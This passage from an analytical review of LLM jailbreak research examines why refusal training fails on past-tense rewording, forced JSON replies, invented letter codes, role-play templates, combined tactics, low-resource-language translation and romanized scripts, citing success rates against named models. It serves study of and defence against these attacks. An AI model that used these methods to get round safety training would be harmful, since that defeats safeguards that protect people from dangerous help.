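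The fine-tuning experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because training on refusals of past-tense requests would both correct a false belief about history and fill a gap in coverage. A better test would train one model on harmful questions about the past and another on harmful requests in some other unfamiliar grammatical form, then compare how broadly each improvement generalizes.

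### Ordinary questions close to known harmful requests

Refusal can also fail without any change of tense, language or format. Addepalli and colleagues studied ordinary questions close in meaning to requests a model already refuses. They picture the safety data as a small region inside the much larger region of pretraining text, surrounded by a border zone of similar prompts. If refusal generalizes at all, it should work in that zone.

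For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they produced about 1,000 related questions in each of two ways. The first method paraphrased the request. The second used a model without safety training to answer the request, then used GPT-4o to write questions that would lead to those answers. Neither method searched for wording that would defeat the target model. A language model assigned the second method's questions about the same probability as the original requests, so they were not unusual as text.

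Addepalli and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one of its related questions drew unsafe answers in at least three out of four attempts. On GPT-4, the paraphrases broke 41 percent of the requests and the questions derived from answers broke 82 percent. On GPT-3.5, the figures were 66 and 93 percent. GPT-4o refuses the original requests, but it readily wrote the second kind of question when given a harmful answer, a task that is probably rare in safety data.

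These rates depend on making about 1,000 attempts at each request. In a separate test on GPT-4o, at least one question derived from an answer succeeded for 89 percent of the requests, but on average only 36 of the 1,000 questions per request succeeded. The average for paraphrases was 22. Most questions near a known harmful request therefore got no unsafe answer, either because refusal generalized or because the question had become harmless.

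Questions closer in meaning to the original succeeded less often. Addepalli and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. When they kept only questions with a similarity of at least 0.7, the success rate on GPT-3.5 was close to 80 percent, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. The drop may mean that refusal weakens with distance, which would support novelty as an explanation, but a higher threshold also leaves fewer questions, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. The distance is also measured from the test request, and the researchers did not know whether that request was in the safety data. They inferred that it probably was for models that refused it consistently.

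The study shows that refusal can fail even when a prompt's language and format are familiar. The topics of these prompts are familiar too, and the prompts are new mainly in their wording and details. One could still attribute the failures to novelty if new wording counts, but almost every prompt is new in that sense, including the great majority that models handle safely. Details taken from a harmful answer may also make a question look more technical or innocent, which could lead the model to misjudge it even if the wording were familiar.

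Any test of an unfamiliar language or format therefore needs a baseline failure rate, measured on ordinary English paraphrases of the same requests with the same number of attempts. For GPT-4o, an average paraphrase succeeded about 2 percent of the time, while the first past-tense rewording succeeded for 57 percent of requests. The two studies used different judges and settings, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large suggests that the past tense has an effect beyond that of rewording alone.

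## Cases where the two kinds of novelty disagree

A prompt can be novel relative to the pretraining data, the safety training data, both, or neither. The grid gives an example of each case and the behaviour that the mismatched-generalization argument predicts for it. JSON is a standard way of writing data as lists and labelled fields.

| | Common in the safety data | Rare in the safety data, or absent |
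|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining | Plain English requests: the model reads them and refuses | Replies in structured formats such as JSON: the model can write them but may not refuse |
| Rare in pretraining, or absent | Role-play templates written to get around refusals: the model refuses | Invented codes: the model cannot read them unless something teaches it the code |

Past-tense questions, Base64 and romanized text may, like JSON, be common in pretraining data but missing from some companies' safety data. Researchers can be certain only about invented codes, because a code invented after the training data were collected can't appear in them.

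### Comparing the two shares

One way to express the disagreement as a single number is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares:

g = log₁₀(p_pre / p_safe).

If g is 0, the unit makes up the same share of both kinds of data. If g is 2, its share of the pretraining data is 100 times its share of the safety data. If g is negative, the unit is more common in the safety data.

Suppose that a language makes up 0.005 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, which is close to Amharic's share of Common Crawl pages, and that a random sample of 50,000 safety examples contains none of it. By the rule of three, the language could still make up as much as 0.006 percent of the safety data. The lowest value of g that fits the sample is therefore

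log₁₀(0.005 / 0.006) ≈ −0.08.

By this measure the sample shows no mismatch, since the language may be slightly more common in the safety data than in pretraining. To show even a tenfold difference, researchers would need to find no instance of the language in 600,000 examples, and all of Olmo 3's training contains fewer than half that many safety prompts.

The pretraining corpus contains 750 million tokens of the language. At 300,000 tokens per novel, that is about 2,500 novels' worth of text, probably enough for a large model to learn much of the language. In the safety training data, a share of 0.006 percent is three examples in 50,000, and the true number may be zero.

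### Why counts matter more than shares

The argument needs the counts because it depends on whether the model has seen enough text to read a kind of prompt and enough refusals to learn to refuse it. The value of g measures neither, since the same share of a smaller corpus is less text. If the 50,000 examples were the complete safety set, p_safe would be zero and g would be infinite, but g would also be infinite for a language with a single page in the corpus.

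Repeating training data also increases the amount of text a model sees in a language without changing that language's share of the data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens in one pass through its data, while the 32-billion version trained on 6 trillion tokens in one and a half passes. A language has about the same share for both models, but the larger model trained on about 50% more text in that language, counting repeats.

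The number of tokens a model needs to learn a new code or language varies, but some experiments give a rough idea. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to work in a new letter code with about 33 million tokens of fine-tuning. A new language would surely take more, because the code only disguised English.

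Training a model to refuse may take very few examples. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that 50 examples of reasoning about safety were enough to give a 7-billion-parameter model a low attack success rate. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 40,000 examples cut attack success rates from 19–38 percent to 1–2.5 percent, and 700 examples selected from that set worked about as well. However, the 50 examples in *Self-Jailbreaking* restored refusals that training on reasoning had weakened, which is probably easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time.

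The 394 past-tense refusals given to GPT-3.5 Turbo had less effect when they made up a smaller share of the fine-tuning data, so share does matter in one respect. A small number of examples also doesn't guarantee success. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a controlled study of reward models, which score responses during training. Including a few examples of a new kind of input did not predict how well those models would handle it.

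The next table gives estimates of g for four units in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Instruct. The estimates compare shares of pretraining tokens with shares of the 110,295 safety prompts in instruction tuning. The comparison is rough because passages and prompts vary in length.

| Unit | Share of pretraining | Share of safety prompts | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 89.7% (all web and academic text) | 99% (assumed) | −0.04 |
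| Computer code | 6.9% | 0.1% (assumed) | 1.8 |
| Prompts disguised to get around refusals | 0.001% (assumed) | Over 20% (estimated) | Below −4.3 |
| A code invented after training | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The estimate for disguised prompts assumes that the part of WildGuardMix that Olmo 3 uses has the same proportions as the full dataset. The estimate leaves out the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak, so the true share is higher. Even if disguised prompts were 100 times as common in pretraining as assumed in the table, g would still be below −2.

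For computer code, g is high, but a 0.1 percent share would still be about 110 safety prompts. If most of those were examples of refusal, they might be enough for refusal to work on code. A large g alone therefore does not predict that refusal will fail.

### Structured formats

Pretraining data contains a lot of JSON, from web pages and code, while the refusals in safety data are mostly prose. If the argument is right, a model will be more likely to answer a harmful request when it has to reply in JSON.

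Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023, along with other restrictions on the reply. The table shows the percentage of the 32 curated requests that each model answered. All three models answered the harmless question correctly under each of these restrictions.

| Required form of the reply | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A JSON list | 34 | 28 | 9 |
| Short words and no punctuation | 22 | 69 | 25 |
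| An encyclopaedia article | 38 | 3 | 0 |

JSON raised the rate for every model, as the argument predicts, and on GPT-4 it worked as well as the full Base64 method. But the rule about short words worked better than JSON on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude. The results for encyclopaedia articles are also hard to explain by novelty alone. All three models had almost certainly trained on plenty of these articles, yet the format had a large effect only on GPT-4. A difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety data might explain why Claude differed from GPT-4, but it would not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, also an OpenAI model, refused nearly everything in this format.

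A required format can also work through competing objectives. A model that must use short words, or fill a list with four-word strings, cannot easily produce the polite refusal it learned. Wei and colleagues classify style restrictions as competing objectives and unusual output formats as mismatched generalization, although their test of JSON output was a style restriction.

*PhantomFill* (2026) shows how strong this pressure can be. It reports tests in which models had to complete JSON forms with required fields that they could not fill in honestly. Many invented an answer. Anthropic's Haiku and Opus models seldom did, but they mostly avoided it by breaking the format. Haiku wrote prose instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. Only one combination of model and form produced neither invented answers nor broken formats, and that form let the model leave a field unanswered.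 Novelty is an unlikely cause, since companies train their models extensively to produce valid JSON.

Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem when every option is harmful. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) argues that such questions make models less likely to refuse because they leave no valid way to decline. In a pilot experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions. The model became safer but began to refuse many harmless questions in the same format. The researchers later reduced these mistaken refusals without losing the safety gain.

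The safety gain could have come from filling a gap in the safety data, but the new examples also taught the model that it could decline instead of choosing an option. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a field for refusals to a JSON reply. The field should help a great deal if the model fails because it cannot both refuse and follow the format, but only a little if it fails because it has seen too few refusals in JSON.

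### Invented codes

On this argument, if a code is new to both the pretraining data and the safety training data, a model that cannot read it should give no harmful help. If the model learns the code from harmless material, it may begin to answer harmful requests written in it, because it has not been trained to refuse in that code.

Li and colleagues tested both predictions. Their main code replaces each letter with another using a fixed key. They fine-tuned some models on coded text and showed others examples in the prompt, then tested them on 100 harmful requests and three sets of harmless questions. The models also replied in code, and the researchers decoded the replies before scoring them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer and the percentage of school mathematics problems solved, in plain English and then in code.

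| Model and training | Unsafe answers, plain / coded | Mathematics, plain / coded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before learning the code | 0 / 0 | 85.7 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on coded text with some harmful examples | 13.3 / 74.3 | 83.0 / 88.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on harmless coded text only | 1.7 / 40.3 | 67.0 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, with the largest share of harmful examples | 5.3 / 79.7 | 65.7 / 60.0 |

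The models that learned from examples in the prompt showed a similar pattern. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.3 to 43.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 12.0 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini did about as well on the mathematics problems in code as in plain English. Both models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The result for Llama with harmless training is the most useful, because the training contained no harmful examples that could have taught the model to comply. Llama learned the code and kept refusing harmful requests in plain English, but it answered two-fifths of those written in code. This is close to what the argument predicts. Gemini's 43 percent is weaker evidence, because its prompts may have included a few harmful examples, as the prompts in a related test of the same model did.

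Even the Llama result may have occurred because fine-tuning taught the model to answer every coded request, rather than because its refusal training failed to carry over to the code. The fine-tuning data contained thousands of coded requests, all of them answered. Researchers could check by teaching a model the code from ordinary coded prose, with no requests or replies, and then testing whether it refuses harmful coded requests.

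Li and colleagues also added random errors to the coded text they gave Llama, which had been fine-tuned on data that included some harmful examples. When they deleted characters, both the model's mathematics score and its rate of unsafe answers fell. At a deletion rate of 40 percent, it solved 1.3 percent of the mathematics problems and gave unsafe answers to 0.7 percent of the harmful requests. When they inserted extra characters at the same rate, it solved none of the problems but still gave unsafe answers to 36 percent of the requests.

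The harmless tests may be harder than the harmful ones, which could explain why the results with inserted characters seem to contradict the premise that a model must be able to read a prompt to give harmful help. Misreading one number in a mathematics problem makes the answer wrong, but a model can recognize the subject of a harmful request from a few words. A fairer harmless test would use open-ended requests of the same length and difficulty as the harmful ones, such as asking for a recipe.

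The code also affected behaviours other than refusal. Gemini agreed with a user's mistaken view in 68.7 percent of coded tests, up from 52.0 percent in plain English, and chose a stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question 15.7 percent of the time, up from 2.0 percent. Developers try to correct these behaviours after pretraining too, so the results fit the idea that later training generalises less widely than abilities learned in pretraining. They also fit the simpler explanation that reading a code makes a model more prone to mistakes.

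Whether the code counts as new depends on whether we consider its key or its general procedure. The key was new, but a model may have learned the procedure from the many letter-substitution codes in puzzle books and on websites. Results were similar for two less common kinds of substitution: Llama gave unsafe answers to 73.3 and 66.7 percent of coded requests, compared with 4.7 and 11.0 percent in plain English. Language games such as Pig Latin also use a rule to disguise a familiar language, so a newly invented game might produce the same pattern if its rule were easy to learn.

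### Enciphered languages

A harmless experiment suggests that models learn much less from a prompt when its language is not just a disguised version of one they know. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked them to work out a fact about its grammar, such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. With ordinary text and up to 128 sentence pairs, shuffling the translations barely changed the scores of the two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They often recognized the language and relied on what they already knew about it.

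The researchers then enciphered the unnamed language, which made it almost impossible to recognize, and the translations now affected accuracy. Increasing the number of sentence pairs from 16 to 128 raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Gemma and 2.3 for Qwen, and shuffling the 128 pairs lowered it by 5.3 points for Gemma and 6.1 for Qwen.

Most of the gain came from Gemma assuming that the unknown language worked like the language of the translations, not from learning from the prompt. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts verbs at the end of a sentence, Gemma wrongly concluded that 74 percent of the languages without this word order had it, compared with 15 percent when it had no translations. English translations helped because the right answer is the same for English on 62 percent of the questions.

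These results help to explain why Li and colleagues' codes were so easy to learn. Once a model can undo a letter code, it has ordinary English and can use what it learned in pretraining. An unfamiliar language has its own vocabulary and grammar, and a model learns little of either from a few hundred sentences in a prompt. Prompts that are new relative to both kinds of data are therefore most likely to get harmful help when a simple rule connects them to something familiar. Counting how often a code appears in the data would not reveal this, because the count is zero whether the code is easy or impossible to learn.

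### Role-play templates

In a role-play template, the user tells the model to play a character who ignores the model's usual rules, then adds a harmful request. Role play is common in pretraining data because of fiction and games, but templates written for chatbots hardly existed before late 2022. They are much more common in safety data because red teamers collect and write them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak data, uses role play as one of its tactics for writing disguised prompts. More recent pretraining data may contain many templates copied from websites, so the same template can be rare in one model's pretraining data and common in a later model's.

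For this group, the argument implies that models will refuse harmful requests, as Claude v1.3 almost always did under the four role-play templates in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The argument does not cover harmless requests.

Wei and colleagues' detailed results show that Claude answered the harmless "unicorn" question correctly under both versions of a fictional "developer mode" and failed under the other two templates. Their main text suggests that it refused under all four.

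Under one of the templates where Claude failed to answer the harmless question, both models refused all 32 harmful requests, but GPT-4 still answered the harmless question with "unicorn". GPT-4 distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless one, while Claude seems to have learned to refuse that template whatever it contained. One harmless question per template is too few to measure how often this happened.

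Claude's mistake has the same source as mismatched generalization. If every role-play prompt in a set of refusals is harmful, the model could learn to refuse either harmful requests or role play. A model that learns to refuse role play will do well on any test made up only of harmful requests, even new ones. Developers can separate the two rules by adding harmless role-play requests. WildGuardMix takes this approach, with about as many harmless disguised prompts as harmful ones. Researchers should therefore look for both harmful and harmless examples before counting a unit as covered by the safety data, since a count of refusals alone would have made role play look like a strength of Claude's training.

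### Familiar parts in new combinations

A prompt can also be new only in how it combines its parts, as Shida and colleagues noted. Suppose two features each appear independently in 1 percent of 110,295 safety prompts. About 11 prompts will contain both. If each feature instead appears in 0.1 percent, or about 110 prompts, the expected number containing both is 0.1, so the safety data will probably contain no example of the combination.

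In WildJailbreak, the possible combinations of tactics far outnumber the training examples. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that the dataset contains more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. Those tactics can form about 84 million pairs. The training set has about 262,000 examples, according to *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025). If each example combined four tactics, the number that worked best in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the set would cover less than 2 percent of the possible pairs. Many of the tactics are probably variations on one another, so the real gap is smaller, but it is still too large to fill by writing an example for every pair.

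Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with two competing-objectives methods, one that dictates how the reply begins and one that restricts the wording of refusals. Their results allow a comparison between this combination and its parts. The last column estimates how often at least one of the three methods would work if their successes were independent.

| Model | Dictated opening | Restricted wording | Base64 | All three combined | At least one, if independent |
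|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 56% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 16% | 38% | 66% | 47% |

On GPT-4, the combination did about as well as trying the three methods separately would have done. On Claude it did better, even though the dictated opening never worked by itself. The Claude result would fit a new combination weakening refusal beyond the effect of its parts, but with only 32 requests it could just barely be chance. If the methods tend to work on the same requests, the last column is too high, and the combinations did better relative to separate attempts than the table suggests.

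Combinations missing from safety training need not lead to failures if refusal generalizes well. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* compares a model trained on 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak with one trained on a fuller set of about 80,000, which included three other types of jailbreak. The second model was more resistant to two further types absent from both sets. The added variety may have helped it learn a broader rule, but its training set was also larger.

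Counting combinations also could not explain everything. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used 1,212 prompts that each placed one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 templates. The researchers estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects to isolate the part that depended on the particular combination. They compared pairs of models that shared a pretraining run with pairs that shared only the data. The correlation between two models in which prompts worked was 0.210 higher when they came from the same run, and the difference rose to 0.525 when only the effects of particular combinations were compared.

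Both models in such a pair had the same count for every combination, yet the most effective template for one model was also the most effective for the other in only 27 percent of comparisons between models from different pretraining runs. The models had only about a billion parameters, and results might be more consistent across larger ones. However, the choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in models' overall failure rates. Counts may therefore help predict how often a model will fail on a kind of prompt, but they are unlikely to predict which combinations of template and request will succeed.

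## Low-resource languages, which are rare in both kinds of data

Low-resource languages are the best-known example of refusal failing on unfamiliar input, but they are a poor test of the mismatched-generalization argument. A language with few web pages is rare in the pretraining corpus and usually rare or absent in the safety examples too, so moving from German to Thai to Zulu raises both kinds of novelty. If unsafe answers become more common along the way, the model may have trained on no refusals in Zulu, or on too little Zulu to recognize harmful requests in it. Machine translation and automatic judges also get worse for rarer languages, so their errors increase along with both kinds of novelty.

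A simple formula shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose that a model understands a harmful request with probability c and refuses the requests it understands with probability r. If it gives no harmful help on requests it misreads, the share of unsafe answers is

c(1 − r).

Novelty relative to pretraining data lowers c, which makes unsafe answers less common, while novelty relative to safety training data lowers r, which makes them more common. But weak pretraining could also lower r, since a model may understand a request well enough to answer it without recognizing that it is harmful. A rise in unsafe answers therefore shows that r fell, but either kind of novelty could be the cause.

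### Translation attacks on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 and labelled the responses by hand. Their best-known result, a 79 percent success rate, counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. The rate for each individual language was much lower. The last column of the table leaves out the unclear responses.

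| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | Unsafe, as a share of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

Hmong looks safer than Zulu in the first column only because GPT-4 gave so many unclear responses in Hmong. It repeated phrases, explained a single word from the request, or only named the language and translated the text. When it responded clearly, it almost never refused. The last column is also imprecise, because Yong and colleagues counted it as a refusal when the model said it did not understand the language.

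Yong and colleagues attribute the failures to unequal safety data, but they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show why translation gets past the safeguards. A comparison with Base64 hints that safety data plays a role. Base64 succeeded on only 0.2 percent of the same requests, although Wei and colleagues had found it effective on GPT-4 a few months earlier with a different set of requests. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against known methods, which would have covered a published encoding but not Zulu.

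In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The paper groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 4.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 14.9 percent in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 3.6 and 10.2 percent. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 11.2 percent with machine translation and 10.2 percent with human translation, so translation errors probably explain little of the increase in low-resource languages.

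Some languages are large exceptions to these averages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 18.1 percent of requests in Thai, a medium-resource language, but to only 7.9 percent in Swahili, a low-resource one. Bengali, at 28.3 percent, accounts for most of the low-resource group's high average.

Deng and colleagues also tested two open models whose results illustrate the confound. Llama 2 Chat gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones (1.7 against 2.2 percent), but many more irrelevant or garbled ones (33.1 against 5.7 percent). SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asia, gave unsafe answers to 4.4 percent of requests in Thai and 6.0 percent in Javanese, but 26.0 percent in Bengali and 30.5 percent in Swahili. Its developers had added Thai and Javanese to both pretraining and fine-tuning, so either addition could explain the difference.

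### The dispute over pretraining

One way to avoid the confound is to give every language the same safety data and see whether the gap remains. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Language Barrier* with Llama 2 7B, a base model without safety training. They translated a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, then trained the model on all of them.

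They scored harm and comprehension separately. The "harmful rate" is the share of harmful responses among harmful responses and refusals, so it leaves out irrelevant responses. The "following rate" is the share of all responses that are relevant. On GPT-4, the harmful rate was at most 2 percent in each of nine high-resource languages and between 25 and 38 percent in the low-resource ones. The following rate was nearly 100 percent in the high-resource languages and between 65 and 82 percent in the low-resource ones. The next table gives harmful rates for the versions of Llama 2.

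| Training | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and the gap appeared only with safety training. Unequal amounts of safety data may explain the gap in Meta's version, but not the gaps after training in all ten languages. Fine-tuning on Kamba, a language of Kenya, did not lower the harmful rate even in Kamba, where it went from 74 to 75 percent. Fine-tuning on English halved the rate in English, from 86 to 43 percent, but lowered it only from 79 to 73 percent in Spanish and did not lower the low-resource average. The reward model picked the better of two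 responses 63 percent of the time in high-resource languages but did no better than chance, at 49 percent, in low-resource ones.

Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck, because a model that has little ability in a language cannot learn much from safety examples in it. Their experiment supports this, with two caveats. The ten languages had equal numbers of examples, but the examples were machine-translated, and the Kamba and Igbo translations were probably much worse than the French ones. The fine-tuned model's following rate was only 28 percent in the low-resource languages, so the harmful rates there describe a small minority of responses.

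Their direct test of pretraining is less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. The extra pretraining lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

Deng and colleagues got a very different result with a small amount of safety data. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 50 pairs of prompts and responses in each of ten languages. Thirty percent of the responses were refusals of unsafe requests, and the rest were ordinary answers. The average unsafe rate in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.2 to 4.0 percent. They also varied the share of refusals, which controls for the effect of fine-tuning itself. On a smaller sample, 82 percent of responses were safe with no refusals in the data, 93 percent with the original mixture, and 98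 percent when every example was a refusal. As the share of refusals rose, accuracy on two ordinary language tests fell from 47 to 41 to 35 percent.

About 15 refusals per language were therefore enough to make a clear difference, which would be surprising if pretraining were the only obstacle. The two results may be compatible. ChatGPT already refused almost everything in English and could read Bengali and Swahili fairly well, so it only had to extend an existing behaviour. Llama 2 had to learn refusal from scratch in languages it could hardly read. If so, safety data help little until a model knows a language well enough. However, Deng and colleagues did not test 500 refusals in English alone, so some of the improvement they found may have come from ChatGPT becoming more cautious in general.

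*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that most of the literature now attributes the poor transfer of safety training between languages to uneven pretraining. But repeatedly finding a correlation between resource level and harm does not favour that explanation over a shortage of refusals in the safety training data.

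### Eighteen languages and four ways of altering text

Changing how a request is written, as well as its language, gives researchers another way to vary novelty. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and paired each with a harmless version that keeps the same sentence structure. They altered every prompt in four ways across 18 languages:

- Standard translation puts the whole prompt into the target language.
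- Code-switching translates only the phrase that makes the prompt harmful and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the prompt, then writes it in another script. Romance languages go into Cyrillic letters and the others into Latin letters.
- Translationese translates the prompt into the target language, back into English and into the target language again, so that it picks up the habits of machine translation.

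They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available, and classified each combination of language and alteration by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. The table shows the percentage of combinations that each model mostly refused in the first three tiers.

| Tier | Languages | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
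|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75 | 88 | 75 |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31 | 50 | 31 |

The fourth tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. Ifebi and colleagues describe the change between tiers 2 and 3 as a sharp transition and suggest that refusal has a threshold. Llama refused 12 combinations of language and alteration in tier 2 and 5 in tier 3, which is a large drop, but each of these tiers has only 16 combinations (four languages with four alterations each). Tier 3 is also mixed. It includes Hindi, which Yong and colleagues had classed as high-resource, and attacks in plain Hindi succeeded against Llama only 15 percent of the time, not far above the tier 1 average of about 8 percent.

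Under standard translation, the success rate on Llama reached 97 percent in Zulu, 98 percent in Scottish Gaelic and 100 percent in Yoruba. Translationese often worked better than standard translation, raising the rate from 14 to 51 percent for Korean on Aya and from 15 to 48 percent for Hindi on Llama. Resource level cannot explain these increases, because the language is the same in both conditions. Repeated translation may have made the wording less familiar or blurred the harmful meaning.

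The success rate of code-switching varied least between tiers. It succeeded on Llama for 82 percent of prompts in Yoruba and 85 percent in Zulu, and on Aya for 62 percent in both. Ifebi and colleagues think it disrupts the model's identification of the language. A simpler possibility is that the model can process the English frame but not the one phrase that makes the request dangerous.

### Misread requests that count as successes

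The rates near 100 percent depend on how Ifebi and colleagues scored the responses. They counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard, an automatic judge, did not classify the response as a refusal. In the notation above, if a model answers every request that it misreads, this rate is

1 − cr,

which approaches 100 percent as comprehension approaches zero. Suppose that a model refuses half of the harmful requests it understands. If it understands all of them, both ways of counting give 50 percent. If it understands only 30 percent, the share of unsafe answers is 15 percent, but the share of non-refusals is 85 percent.

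Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent responses, but their filter checked only language, characters and length. A fluent Yoruba paragraph on the wrong subject would pass, so the high coherence scores do not show that the models understood the prompts.

Other studies of the same models suggest that the inflation is large. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), human annotators found that Llama 3.1 8B refused no Yoruba prompts, which agrees with the 100 percent in *Minionese*. But the highest rate of successful attacks in Yoruba for any model tested was 41 percent, for GPT-4o mini, so Llama's rate was no higher than that. Qwen3 32B had a rate of only 1 percent because it understood almost none of the prompts.

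A similar comparison is possible for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili. *Minionese* reports a success rate of 96 percent, while Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found unsafe answers to 36 percent of AdvBench requests. The translations and judges differed, but a gap of 60 points is hard to explain unless many responses neither refused nor helped.

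Direct tests also suggest that models understand harmful requests less well in lower-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, when asked to summarize the goal of a harmful request, recovered 99.2 percent of the goals in English but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, counts off-target answers separately from harmful ones and finds a clear resource pattern only when the two are considered together. The confound would produce this pattern, because rarity can lead to either kind of failure.

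Ifebi and colleagues could get a better measure from data they already have. Their models answered the harmless version of every prompt, so checking whether those answers were relevant would give an estimate of c for each language and alteration.

### Transliteration

Transliteration is the clearest evidence that resource level alone cannot explain the failures. Chinese and Korean are well represented in training data, and the models mostly refused harmful requests in their usual scripts. But harmful requests in romanized Korean succeeded 99 percent of the time on Llama and 98 percent on Aya, and those in romanized Chinese succeeded 97 percent of the time on Llama. Transliterating Yoruba lowered its success rate to zero on both Aya and Qwen, although plain Yoruba had succeeded on Qwen 75 percent of the time.

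The zero rates for romanized Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic may be unreliable. Both languages already use the Latin alphabet, and the paper does not explain what romanizing them involved. If it left the text unchanged, the rates should have matched those for standard translation. On Qwen, the paper also puts romanized Yoruba 38 points below the English baseline and Scottish Gaelic 44 points below it. If both rates were zero, as the paper reports, the same baseline would have to be both 38% and 44%, and neither fits a model that reliably refuses in English. A fault in the conversion or the scoring could have produced the zeros, so the high rates for Korean and Chinese are more reliable evidence.

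Those high rates show that novelty depends on the written form as well as the language. A model may have trained on billions of tokens in Chinese characters and very few in Latin letters. Romanization can also remove information. The example in *Minionese* has no tone marks, so one syllable can stand for many characters. Romanized Chinese is therefore probably both rare in the two kinds of data and harder to read, so a form of the original confound applies here too.

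Romanized Arabic is a better case because Arabic speakers commonly use it online. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 91 percent of harmful requests in Arabic script and 11.5 percent in Latin letters. Qwen3 4B's refusal rate fell from 94 to 5 percent, yet the model could pick out the Arabic original of a romanized request from among close paraphrases in 78.5 percent of trials. Refusal also returned when the models decoded the text first. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain most of Qwen's failures to refuse.

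Matching a request to its original may still be easier than noticing unprompted that it is harmful. *BanglaShield* (2026) asked models to classify prompts by severity. They labelled 47.0 percent of unsafe prompts in Bangla script as safe, and 63.4 percent of similar prompts in romanized Bangla. So romanization also affects how models judge harm, even when they do not have to decide whether to refuse.

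The weakness may not be specific to safety training either. *Script Gap* (2025) tested models on sorting health messages in Indian languages by urgency and found that they performed 8.6 percent worse on average when the text was romanized. The models often described the patient's symptoms correctly in their written reasoning but then chose the wrong category. The task doesn't call for refusals, so these errors suggest that models are generally less reliable at using what they read in an unusual script.

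### Probes of internal activations

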